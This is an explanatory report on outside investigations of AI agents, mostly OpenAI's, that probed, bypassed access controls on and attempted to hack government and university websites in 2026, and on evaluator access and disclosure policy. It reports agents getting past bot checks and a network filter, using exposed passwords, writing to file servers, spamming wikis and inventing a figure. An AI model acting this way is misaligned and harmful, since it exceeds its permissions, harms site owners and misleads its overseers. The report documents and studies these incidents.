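Investigators soon found more affected sites. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's rogue AI agents accessed more websites to communicate than originally believed*, citing Reuters, reports six independent investigations and 18 to 23 affected sites. The investigators connected the sites through identical strings of data, similar usernames, timestamps and the same obscure questions, such as ones about cancer rates in Iowa. Agents made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high-school teacher, according to Fortune (2026). Their repeated requests to a public statistics page at Vanderbilt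 University left behind their queries about FBI crime data and somebody's access key.

Transluce also found similar activity from well before the wiki, as well as agents trying to hack websites while working on tasks unrelated to hacking.

### Activity from March 2026, and perhaps November 2025

Most of Transluce's evidence in the first report comes from urlquery.net, a free service that opens a web page in a remote browser and publishes a record of the result. Security staff use it to check a suspicious link without risking their own computers. An agent that can't open a page itself can submit its address to the service and read the record.

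Cable and colleagues collected about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents. The earliest clear case is from 6 March 2026, when an agent was looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics. After a direct request failed, the agent tried a tool that extracts a page's text, then a more elaborate workaround that required some programming. From mid-April, the same workaround appears in thousands of requests. The earliest activity in previous reports, an attack on the software library RubyGems, began on 5 May, about two months after the Thai case.

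The evidence from November 2025 is weaker. It consists of bursts of requests for Thai government data and old theme-park statistics. These attempts were simpler than the later ones, and Cable and colleagues are less sure that the same agents made them. But they look like somebody working through a particular question, and they concern some of the same sources as the later requests.

Judging by the dates, the agents seem to have progressed from looking things up in November to getting around access limits in March and probing for security weaknesses in May. Cable and colleagues propose that the agents may have learned this over one or more training runs, but say their evidence does not prove it.

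The same sequence could occur without learning. The operator might have switched to a more capable model, or set harder questions whose answers were on better-protected sites. Running more agents would also make rare behaviour easier to find. If 1 task in 10,000 leads to a hacking attempt, the expected number of attempts rises from 0.1 to 10 when an operator goes from 1,000 tasks to 100,000.

A better measure would be how often agents escalate after a site refuses them, calculated separately for each month and using only questions that recur. The Thai government data is a possible starting point because agents sought it in both November and March, but a handful of cases would not be enough. OpenAI could measure this much more easily for its own agents, since it knows which model version was running on each date.

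### The five main targets

The table lists the cases in which agents went beyond looking for another route to the data and sent probes, requests designed to test a site for security weaknesses. Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* gives the probe counts for New Mexico and Data USA, a platform that combines public data from different parts of the US government.

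| Target | Date in 2026 | What the agents wanted | Recorded scale | Outcome | Transluce's attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico's digital library | 25–26 May | A photograph | 7 probes | No sign of success | No direct link to OpenAI |
| Data USA | 28 May | Education data | 12 probes | No sign of success | OpenAI's wiki swarm |
| Library and Archives Canada | 28 May and 9 June | Divorce records, 1905–1911 | 899 requests, including 13 probes | Apparently failed | Not confidently OpenAI |
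| US Department of Education | 17 June | School statistics | More than 200,000 requests, including a basic hacking attempt | Failed | Apparently OpenAI |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | 20–21 June | Data on medicines | A small number of probes | Public file downloaded, no sign of a break-in | OpenAI's wiki swarm |

The hacking attempts were a small part of what the agents did. Agents sent the Department of Education an average of more than two requests a second over the day, but nearly all were ordinary queries to a public database. In the 40 seconds before the hacking attempt, they sent a series of odd values in place of a US state code. Cable and colleagues say the purpose of this series is unclear without access to the agents' reasoning. A programmer might do the same to learn how an unfamiliar database responds to bad input. The hacking attempt that followed is harder to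 explain innocently because it used a well-known way of getting around a site's filters.

In the Australian case, agents ran into bot protection on the institute's main site. They then downloaded a file from a pre-production server, which organisations use to prepare material before release. The file was public, but the institute had not meant visitors to get it from that server.

On the day Transluce published its first report, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that OpenAI agents had entered government websites. Cable and colleagues thought this probably overlapped with their own case. But the most serious intrusion officials described was on 18 June, two days earlier, at a different site, the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service. The agent reached non-public files there and, according to *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (Nolan,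 2026), gained the ability to write to file servers. Officials said the portal held statistics and no individual medical information. This intrusion isn't among the three hacking attempts that Transluce found in the scanning service's records.

Even failed attempts are informative because of the tasks that led to them. One agent tested a government website for weaknesses after being given a question about school counsellors, which gave it no obvious reason to do so. OpenAI's agents also broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, but that attack could be attributed to the exercise they were taking part in. Exame's *O ChatGPT pode hacker governos?* (2026) explains that OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards deliberately reduced.

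A reward for correct answers, like the one that may have encouraged o3 to guess, would give agents a reason to get data by improper routes, because they may still earn full marks if the grader checks only the answer. The public records are consistent with this explanation, but they don't include the rewards or the agents' reasoning.

### Linking the requests to OpenAI

Transluce had to compare the requests with traffic of known origin to identify the operator. In the Data USA and Australian institute cases, it relied on the targets, tactics and timing that the requests shared with the wiki swarm.

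How much a similarity proves depends on how likely it would be if somebody else had sent the requests. In symbols,

$$\frac{P(\text{OpenAI} \mid E)}{P(\text{other} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{OpenAI})}{P(\text{other})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{OpenAI})}{P(E \mid \text{other})},$$

where $E$ is a piece of evidence and "other" means any other operator. The left side is the odds that OpenAI was responsible once one knows $E$. If the evidence would be equally likely with another operator, the last fraction is 1 and the odds don't change.

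Popular data sources are weak evidence by this standard because many companies' agents use them, while obscure ones are stronger evidence unless several companies took their questions from the same published test. The best timing evidence is that the scans using the elaborate workaround collapsed on the same day as the wiki activity. One company shutting down its agents would explain both, whereas another developer would have had no particular reason to stop that day.

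But this applies to the traffic as a whole and can't show who sent each request. All five cases in the table fall between 24 May and 22 June, the period of the wiki activity, but Transluce still doesn't confidently attribute the Canadian one to OpenAI. It says only that the tactics in that case are consistent with those of OpenAI's agents.

For the Department of Education, Cable and colleagues had further clues in the queries themselves, which matched a question in DeepSearchQA, a public set of web-research questions from Google. The question asks which of four southern states had the highest ratio of school counsellors to students reported as victims of race-related harassment or bullying in 2017–18. The codes in the queries corresponded to that school year, race-based bullying and the four states.

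This is very good evidence of what the agents were doing, but it hardly helps identify who ran them, since anyone can use a public benchmark. The other clue is more useful for that, because more than 10,000 requests carried a tag beginning with "oai", a common abbreviation for OpenAI. Of those requests, 99.6 per cent used the query codes that fitted the question.

The 10,000 tags may amount to only a few independent pieces of evidence, because a few programs could have produced them all. A program was probably adding the tags automatically, since the digits after the letters in the example that Cable and colleagues give are a computer timestamp from 17 seconds before the archive saved the page. About 95 per cent of the requests had no tag, and their connection with OpenAI depends on the task and the date.

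Suppose, using invented percentages, that OpenAI and some other operator seemed equally likely to be running the agents before the tags were seen. If OpenAI's agents would use such a tag in 20 per cent of cases and other agents in 0.1 per cent, the tags would raise the odds in favour of OpenAI to 200 to 1. If other agents would use one in 2 per cent of cases, the odds would be only 10 to 1. The conclusion depends on how often agents label themselves wrongly, which nobody has measured.

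An impostor is unlikely to have made the requests, which date from June. The press did not report on the wiki until September, so a hoaxer would have had little reason to impersonate OpenAI's agents to look up school statistics. It is more plausible that an agent was mislabelled, because what a model writes about itself can be wrong.

Later work with Transluce's data found a stronger link for another target. In *OpenAI agents tried to bruteforce a UN website's API fields*, Rowan H-J (2026) examined more than 16,500 scans of a statistics site belonging to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. On 6 June, 40 minutes after one of these scans, a user created a page on another wiki that listed the exact addresses in the scans. This wiki's access logs were available and showed 54 IP addresses behind that page and related activity. Edits from 45 of them also appeared on the wiki that OpenAI's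 agents used.

All 54 addresses belonged to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Many companies besides OpenAI use Azure, so this alone would prove little. The overlap of 45 addresses is much stronger evidence, because two unrelated customers would be unlikely to share so many. Some of the requests also contained labels referring to OpenAI or ChatGPT. Rowan H-J concluded that OpenAI's agents were "highly likely" to be responsible, which seems fair. Transluce had not analysed these scans in its report, so releasing the data led to a finding it might not have made itself.

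### Other companies' models in October

Transluce's volunteers published three more cases in October 2026. One, from 4 October, concerns a question about a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner. The question came from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions. Two sets of requests used public web services to analyse the recording, and one set spread its program over 42 web addresses. Another post, from 14 October, describes searches of five newspaper archives. The volunteers could not identify the model or the operator in either case.

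The third post, also from 14 October, does name models: MiniMax M3 and M2.7, GLM 5 and 5.2, and Grok 4.5. Transluce's summary describes attempts during benchmark runs to get past bot checks and a registration step involving the US Environmental Protection Agency. It says the volunteers did not establish that any attempt succeeded.

None of these models is OpenAI's, so the behaviour isn't peculiar to one company. That somewhat weakens the case against OpenAI wherever it depends on tactics alone. If agents from several developers respond to a blocked page in similar ways, the response can't identify the developer. Knowing which model was used doesn't show who ran it either. For example, anyone can download GLM-5.2 and run it on a benchmark without its developer knowing.

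A case found by the Swarmchasers, a loose group of researchers who met at an AI hackathon, shows how these inferences can go wrong. The group was following agents that used urlquery.net to get data from Amap, a map service owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. The agents were looking up which entrances visitors used at zoos, parks and hospitals. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent fleet likely from Chinese firm Tencent pulled data* reports that the researchers traced the agents to servers at Tencent, a rival of Alibaba. A name in the traffic suggested that the agents ran on Tencent's Hunyuan models. Another 211 scans had the label "claude", although the code behind them resembled that of Chinese models.

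Tencent then acknowledged that the agents were running on its infrastructure but said it was using them to evaluate other companies' models. According to TechRadar's *'Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior'*, the Swarmchasers counted more than 2,600 attempts in 11 days, most unsuccessful. If Tencent's account is true, the investigators identified the operator correctly, but the clue about the model was misleading.

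In Transluce's first report, Cable and colleagues found similar scans as late as 16 September. Nolan reports that the activity may have continued until 20 September and that the latest of it included failed attempts to get into a cryptocurrency exchange. OpenAI had announced stricter controls on 18 August, so the scans could mean that the controls were failing. They could equally have come from somebody else's agents, since many others were using the same service within weeks.

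### What the records leave out

The scanning service allows private scans, which the public can't see, and agents may also have reached, or tried to reach, websites by other means. The absence of clear activity before March 2026 is therefore weak evidence that none took place. Transluce's statement that none of the hacking attempts appears to have succeeded likewise applies only to the attempts in its data.

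The wiki records also have gaps. One wiki kept only edits longer than 64 characters and another only those longer than 100, so some short messages are permanently lost. Even a complete record would show only what the agents sent and received. OpenAI has the agents' chains of thought, which might reveal whether an agent knew it was attempting something forbidden.

Some scans in the data may not come from agents. Professional security testers also use scanning services, and their work can look like an attack. Cable and colleagues could point to the surrounding requests, in which somebody first tried to get a particular statistic in ordinary ways, which is more typical of an agent trying to answer a question than of a security tester. The source of an isolated scan will be less obvious.

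The number of scans also doesn't show how many agents were involved. One agent can send thousands of requests about a single question, so a total of 30,000 could come from a few hundred tasks or far more. Calculating how often an agent responds to a refusal by attempting to hack the site requires the number of tasks. Website owners' server logs would help confirm whether an attempt failed, but only the operator knows how many agents faced the same obstacle and gave up.

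### What OpenAI and the authorities said

OpenAI did not immediately respond when Nolan asked about the first report. It later acknowledged some of the activity researchers had found and said it was reviewing incidents involving its agents, according to Mint.

On 25 September, OpenAI published more details of this review. MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* reports that OpenAI had by then notified dozens of organisations and was still notifying others. The behaviour it had found included bypassing access controls, using login details left exposed online, and "agent spam", such as turning public wikis into message boards. OpenAI said that government sites appeared partly because research tasks often send models to authoritative sources.

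OpenAI generally doesn't name the organisations it notifies, to protect them. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many of Transluce's cases are among the dozens, or how many cases Transluce missed.

The review also changed OpenAI's view of the July attack. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had first treated the attack mainly as a security problem, but had since concluded that the models were "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". Cable and colleagues had reached a similar explanation for their cases from the public records alone. OpenAI was writing about a different attack, but it had far more evidence, so its agreement lends their explanation some support.

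OpenAI confirmed two cases involving US federal agencies and was still investigating a third. Outlook India's *In America, OpenAI's "Rogue" AI Agents Are Now Showing Up* keeps them apart better than most of the coverage:

- Agents copied public information from two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI found no use of the agency's accounts and no access to non-public information.
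- An agent used login details that it had found online to get data from the Census Bureau. The data was public, but OpenAI accepted that the agent should not have used the login, as Gulf News' *OpenAI's AI agents crossed the line on US government websites* reports.
- The Department of Education said that the hacking attempt reported by Transluce had not affected its website or databases. According to Exame's *Agentes da OpenAI acessaram sites do governo dos EUA sem autorização* (2026), OpenAI described this as a suspected incident that it was investigating.

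Transluce also reported activity on websites of the White House, the Justice Department and several US states, among others. Agents used these sites in unintended ways and sometimes broke the sites' rules, but Transluce did not classify this as hacking. It could not attribute all of the activity to OpenAI, and it found no case in this data of agents obtaining non-public information.

OpenAI disclosed an incident that resembles o3's invented actions. An agent looking for the tax revenue of an American county found an exposed password and used it without permission. When that didn't produce the answer, it made up a figure, according to Exame. A grader who looked only at the final answer would probably have caught the false figure, but might have rewarded the agent if the password had led to the right one.

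Transluce reported its findings to the Canadian government on 28 September. The next day, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security said it was aware of possible suspicious activity by AI agents but had no indication of a breach, according to The Canadian Press' *AI agent attempted to hack Library and Archives Canada* (2026).

The Australian government was more concerned, partly because OpenAI had told it about the Medicare intrusion only on 10 September, 12 weeks after it happened. The government opened an investigation. In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer apologised at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney and acknowledged that the company should have told the government sooner, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*.

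### How the press reported the findings

News organisations in many countries covered the reports, but they did not always keep Transluce's caution about attribution. Transluce had connected two of the attacks to the wiki swarm, but Nolan wrote that it had connected them to the swarm that broke into Hugging Face. The people who discovered the wiki believe that those were different agents. OpenAI was responsible for both swarms, so the mistake doesn't change which company is accountable, but it makes the ordinary research agents look like part of the much more serious July attack.

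Some headlines also went further than the evidence. The Insider titled a Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США* ("OpenAI's AI agents attacked the US Department of Education's website"), but in the text it described the agents as only "presumably" connected with the company. The Canadian Press, by contrast, repeated Transluce's statement that it did not confidently attribute the Canadian case to OpenAI.

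People in the US were already worried about AI agents when the findings came out. DiMolfetta (2026), in *OpenAI agents accessed Census, SEC data and tried to hack Education website*, noted that former officials had warned in August that autonomous agents might intrude on government systems without anyone intending it. CBS News, in *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*, also reported that the disclosure came amid heightened concern about agents acting outside human control.

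### The pause in late September

Around 25 September, OpenAI announced that it had paused "all training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" on its most capable models, as quoted by Tom's Hardware. The phrase "with tool-use" may apply to all three activities, in which case OpenAI could have continued training that didn't involve tools, but most of the press took the announcement to mean that training had stopped.

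News agencies gave different reasons for the pause. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), reported that OpenAI traced it to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), linked it to the agents' activity on US government websites over the summer.

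OpenAI's explanation is more specific and should carry more weight. In it, OpenAI doesn't mention Transluce's findings as the trigger. Still, Transluce published its first report three days after that incident and two days before the announcement, so public pressure may have affected how quickly or broadly OpenAI acted.

Compared with the scanning records, the 20 September incident is also better evidence that the controls announced in August were insufficient, because there is no doubt whose agent was involved. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI said it would resume the paused work only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place.

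## What the cases show about investigation from outside

Transluce didn't need OpenAI's permission to study the web traffic of AI agents, because the scanning service and the web archive had already published it, but it could test o3 before release only because OpenAI allowed it to. The table compares the main cases on this and other points. "None known" means there is no public sign of something, though it may have happened.

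| Case | Who controlled access | Developer's view of a draft | What Transluce released | Checks by others | What the developer did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Nobody, once Meta had published the weights | None known | Monitor's code, neuron descriptions | Related experiments, but no known repeat of the 1,280 questions | None known |
| o3 | OpenAI | Two OpenAI researchers commented | Example conversations | Users' stories, but no known repeat of the automated tests | Cited the report, trained GPT-5 to admit when it can't do a task |
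| Codex comparison | OpenAI, through its ordinary service | None known | Transcripts, instructions | None known | None known |
| WeirdChat | Nobody, since the weights are public | None known | Prompts, transcripts | None known | None known |
| Mental health | The developers, three of which gave extra access | None known | Transcripts, judgments, data on usage | None known | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic commented |
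| Agents on the web | The services that published the records | None known | Records of the requests | One researcher linked further scans to OpenAI | Reviewed incidents, notified organisations, paused some work |

Both people who commented on the o3 draft, Stephen McAleer and Miles Wang, were researchers at OpenAI. Comments from a developer can prevent mistakes, such as errors about which tools the test version had, but they can also lead an evaluator to soften a conclusion. Readers can't tell whether either happened here without seeing the draft, so it would help if evaluators published a short list of the changes they made in response to a developer's comments.

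### What the developer may already have known

Outside investigators are supposed to find things a developer has missed. OpenAI accepts this in principle. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against blind spots as one reason for inviting outside assessments.

Transluce's o3 report described invented code runs that OpenAI had not reported, but OpenAI may already have known about them. OpenAI had the model's chains of thought and could have noticed the behavior before Transluce did. Outsiders can establish only that OpenAI's system card for o3 contained no measurement of it.

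The attempted hack of the US Department of Education is more likely to be something Transluce discovered, because OpenAI was still calling it a suspected incident after Transluce had reported it. However, OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare intrusion 13 days before Transluce's first report on the agents.

Which of these happened doesn't matter to a user deciding whether to believe o3 when it claims to have run a program, but it matters a great deal to anyone judging the quality of OpenAI's own tests. The developer could help show which it was by writing down what it already knows about a behaviour and giving the evaluator a dated copy before seeing the evaluator's results.

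Transluce's new work at OpenAI could provide another answer, since it covers both the content and the quality of the company's alignment tests. Transluce could check which behaviours it had found from outside would have been caught by those tests, such as invented code runs or the patterns in WeirdChat.

### Published data and memorable examples

When Transluce releases its data, other people can find mistakes in its work or build on it. The best example is its records of agent activity, which a researcher outside the lab used to trace the scans of a UN website to OpenAI's agents.

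Most people never look at the data, and a striking example spreads much further than the figures reported with it. Many readers heard that o3 claimed to own a MacBook, but probably far fewer heard that Transluce had designed its automated tests to bring out false claims.

Openness also does little good when nobody uses it. The Llama experiment is much easier to check than the o3 report, but so far this has made little practical difference. In the experiment, the correct answer always had fewer digits after the decimal point. Anyone could have tested whether this explained the result since the experiment was published in October 2024, but no such test seems to have appeared.

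Even a careful check of the data can't show that a result holds in other settings. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the settings where the tests took place. This applies to developers' own tests as much as to Transluce's. The agents' web traffic avoids the problem because it happened on the real internet, but it doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

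### Whether publication changes a model

*The case for evaluating model behaviors*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that public measurement gives developers a reason to improve. If everyone knew how sycophantic each model was, no company would want to have the most sycophantic one. The essay also argues that behaviours are easier to influence than capabilities because developers have conflicting incentives. For example, a model that flatters its users may be more popular, but a public ranking could give its developer enough reason to reduce the flattery.

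None of the cases cleanly tests whether outside investigation leads developers to change their models. Meta can't change copies of Llama 3.1 that people have already downloaded. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to admit failure more often, but it had other reasons to do so. In the mental health evaluation, the newer models had improved before Transluce published its results, so publication can't have caused the improvement.

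A better test would compare behaviours that an evaluator reports with similar ones that it measures but keeps private for a while. Suppose the rate of the reported behaviours falls from 20 to 8 per cent between one generation of models and the next, while the rate of the private ones falls from 20 to 14 per cent. General progress would explain a fall of 6 points in both groups, and publication could explain the further 6-point fall in the reported group.

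Some of that extra fall might come from developers training their models on the published prompts, which would leave the behaviour in place on other prompts. The evaluator would need new prompts for the reported behaviours too. Transluce's disclosure rules allow this, because the lab can withhold some prompts to check later whether a developer has fixed a flaw.

Developers are also free to ignore outside investigators' findings. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) made this complaint about the tests that the British government's AI Security Institute ran on an OpenAI model. The institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards that works on many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the institute could not properly test the final version before release. The finding apparently led to a change,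 but the public still had only OpenAI's word that it worked.

### Speed and the withdrawal of access

The public learned from Transluce, on the day o3 was released, that the model claimed to have taken actions it had not taken. OpenAI published its own measurements of similar behaviour 113 days later, when it released GPT-5. In the meantime, people who relied on o3 had a warning they would otherwise have had to piece together from other users' stories.

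The agent reports were much slower. Transluce described the attempt on the Department of Education 105 days after it happened. Still, OpenAI generally doesn't name the organisations its agents have affected, so the public might never have heard of the attempt without the outside investigation.

Early warnings like the one about o3 depend on the developer's goodwill. A company that dislikes a report can refuse access next time without giving a reason, and can retire a model before others have repeated the work. OpenAI has since taken o3 out of production, though there is no sign that it did so to prevent further tests. Investigations of published weights don't depend on the developer in this way. Investigations of public web records still depend on others to a lesser extent, because a service could stop publishing the records or agents could choose its private option.

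Transluce's experience with OpenAI is mildly encouraging. It published two reports linking the company's agents to attempted hacks in September 2026, and in November OpenAI chose it as one of four outside assessors. OpenAI was under heavy pressure at the time and needed assessors the public would trust, so it may be less tolerant when the pressure eases.

### Who pays for Transluce

Transluce discloses how much of its revenue comes from people with a stake in the companies it studies. In 2025, 6 per cent came from the personal holdings of OpenAI employees and 32 per cent from those of Anthropic employees, all as unrestricted donations. None of the lab's revenue came from AI developers as organisations, and by 3 November 2026 it had never carried out a paid evaluation. That statement doesn't cover its pilot with OpenAI, which it announced later.

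More than a third of Transluce's money came from employees of two companies. If they donated shares in their employers, or money from selling them, Transluce's income depends partly on how well those companies do. Donors can also stop giving if they dislike a report, and Transluce has no rule that could prevent this.

Transluce's record shows no clear bias against OpenAI, although a handful of cases couldn't reveal a slight one. Bias is a concern because Anthropic's employees gave Transluce five times as much money as OpenAI's did. Transluce's best-known findings do concern OpenAI, but there are innocent reasons for this, since OpenAI offered access to o3 and its agents left messages across a public wiki. Transluce's study of user awareness also concentrated on Anthropic's Claude and found that it behaved differently towards an Anthropic employee.

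Transluce has rules to limit such conflicts. It refuses money that would give a funder editorial control or put a subject off limits, and it owns no shares in AI developers. It discloses computing credits and other in-kind support in the research that used them. When a developer pays for an evaluation, Transluce must disclose the payment and require the developer to do the same.

For evaluations meant to inform the public about a particular system, Transluce bars anyone who works for the developer or has a significant financial interest in it. The interests of a spouse or dependant count as well. This is a sensible rule, but it has some gaps:

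- It requires people to step aside only from evaluating the company in which they have an interest. Somebody with a large stake in Anthropic could still evaluate OpenAI, although Transluce would have to disclose any funding from a competitor or its staff.
- The policy doesn't say how large an interest must be to count as significant.
- The rules cover employees, board members and contractors whom Transluce's staff directly supervise. Of the four main contributors to the first report on agents, only Selena Zhang gave Transluce as an affiliation in Cable and colleagues, so the rules may not have applied to the others.
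- The funding figures count donors as developer employees only if they worked for a developer when they gave. A donation from someone who had left OpenAI the month before and kept all their shares would not be in the 6 per cent.

A conflict-of-interest policy of this kind cannot remove an evaluator's need for access. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow the current pilot with a longer assessment and broader access in early 2027. Transluce therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI until then, even if it receives no money.

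### Disclosure and the AEF-1 standard

An evaluator that finds a flaw has to decide whether to tell the developer before making it public. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, dated 27 August 2026, treats two kinds of flaw differently.

A security vulnerability is a reproducible weakness that nearly everyone would consider undesirable, that attackers could soon use to do real harm, and that has a feasible technical fix. Universal jailbreaks can qualify. Transluce generally tells the developer about such vulnerabilities first and, if the system is already public, waits no more than 60 days before publishing. It may agree to wait longer if the developer is making a genuine effort to fix the problem.

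Most of what Transluce studies falls under behavioural flaws, which include deception, sycophancy and harm to users' mental health. For these flaws, it decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. It considers whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it during the delay, and whether secrecy would benefit the public. If a chatbot tends to reinforce delusions, for example, immediate publication helps people choose a safer one and does little to help attackers. o3's invented actions would probably have counted as a behavioural flaw if the policy had existed in 2025.

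The policy has an exception for binding agreements. A developer that gives Transluce privileged access may require a non-disclosure agreement, and Transluce then promises only to follow the spirit of its policy as far as the agreement allows. The 60-day limit is therefore least certain to apply when Transluce has the deepest access. The policy also doesn't mention the victims of a misbehaving agent, but Cable and colleagues report that on 25 September 2026 Transluce told the Department of Education about the attempted hack, five days before publishing the details.

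Transluce designed both policies to be consistent with AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, published the standard on 4 December 2025. AEF-1 requires evaluators to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy (requirement 2.3) and a policy for disclosing vulnerabilities (requirement 5.4).

Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to its *Governance* page, and the forum set the standard that Transluce itself claims to meet. This is common when a profession is new, and a published policy lets outsiders notice when an evaluator breaks its own rules. But these two requirements don't by themselves make the rules strict, so an evaluator with a weaker policy might also comply.

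### Proposals for measuring behaviour in public

In July 2026, Transluce published *Toward a public science of model behavior*, an essay on what should replace scattered studies and companies' self-reports. It argues that developers' system cards vary too much in method and give too little detail for anyone to use them to hold the companies accountable.

The essay proposes three components for a behaviour test. The first is a simulated setting that resembles real use and testers can replay with each new model. The second is an AI judge with a rubric, which people refine by looking at examples of model behaviour. The third is enough consistency to compare companies' models with each other and over time. WeirdChat and the mental health evaluation, which came out in the following weeks, largely fit this description.

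Transluce also wants shared infrastructure so that outsiders can dispute a test and reuse its parts. For instance, a clinician could add a more realistic patient to the mental health evaluation, or somebody could apply a new rubric to old transcripts. Checks like the missing one on Llama would then take less work, but they would still need people with the time and motive to run them, and a lack of such people seems to have been the main obstacle so far.

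Some of the people who helped with the essay have close ties to the companies it would hold to account. Wojciech Zaremba, who co-founded OpenAI, commented on a draft, and Transluce also thanked Sam Bowman and Sam Marks, who have worked on alignment at Anthropic. People with this experience know which measurements are practical, and the essay acknowledges them by name. Their involvement further suggests that the field is small and that expert evaluators with no connection to the developers would be hard to find.

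### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Four days later, Transluce published *Some Focus Areas for Embedded Evaluations and How to Approach Them*. On 18 September, the AI Evaluator Forum called on all frontier AI companies to embed evaluators, in an open letter with more than 200 signatories.

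Anthropic gave details on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can remove information in certain narrow categories, and METR may publicly object to what it removes.

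Most of Anthropic's other evaluators will have less freedom. The company plans three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in this tier while it reviews part of an Anthropic risk report.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, and admits that the comparison is imperfect. The most important difference is that a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. Anthropic also wants evaluators who don't depend on it financially, but the first one it named was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, which is paying for the evaluation.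 A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

OpenAI announced its own agreements on 16 November, with Transluce, METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI describes the access as "deep" and says it includes some of the resources its own researchers use. Transluce will have the alignment tests and their results, some unreleased models and the chance to talk to relevant staff.

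Many critics thought this fell well short of what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't pre-approved. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had recently fired, had been its technical contact for two outside investigations of the Hugging Face attack. He called the promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon.

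OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to talk to people not on the approved list.

The critics are right that this is not employee-like access, but how much that matters depends on the question. Transluce mainly needs the test, its results and the models to find out whether a test of deception measures deception, and it will have all of these in some form. Access to Slack would be far more useful for learning whether OpenAI ignores its own safety rules. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, observes that none of the four assessments addresses that question.

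He also reports that Transluce is not allowed to tell the public what it finds about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which seems a more serious restriction for its work. In the o3 case, Transluce had fairly shallow access and published everything on the day of the release. It can learn much more at OpenAI's offices, but it may be unable to publish what it finds about the newest models. Transluce could partly make up for this by publishing how many findings it had to leave out and which parts of OpenAI's tests they concerned, if its agreement allows that.

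Embedded evaluation is also voluntary, so a company can end it. That will partly change in Illinois in 2028, when a new law takes effect for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) explains that these companies will have to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries. They will presumably still choose their own auditors, and experts have objected to the embedded evaluators partly because companies choose them.
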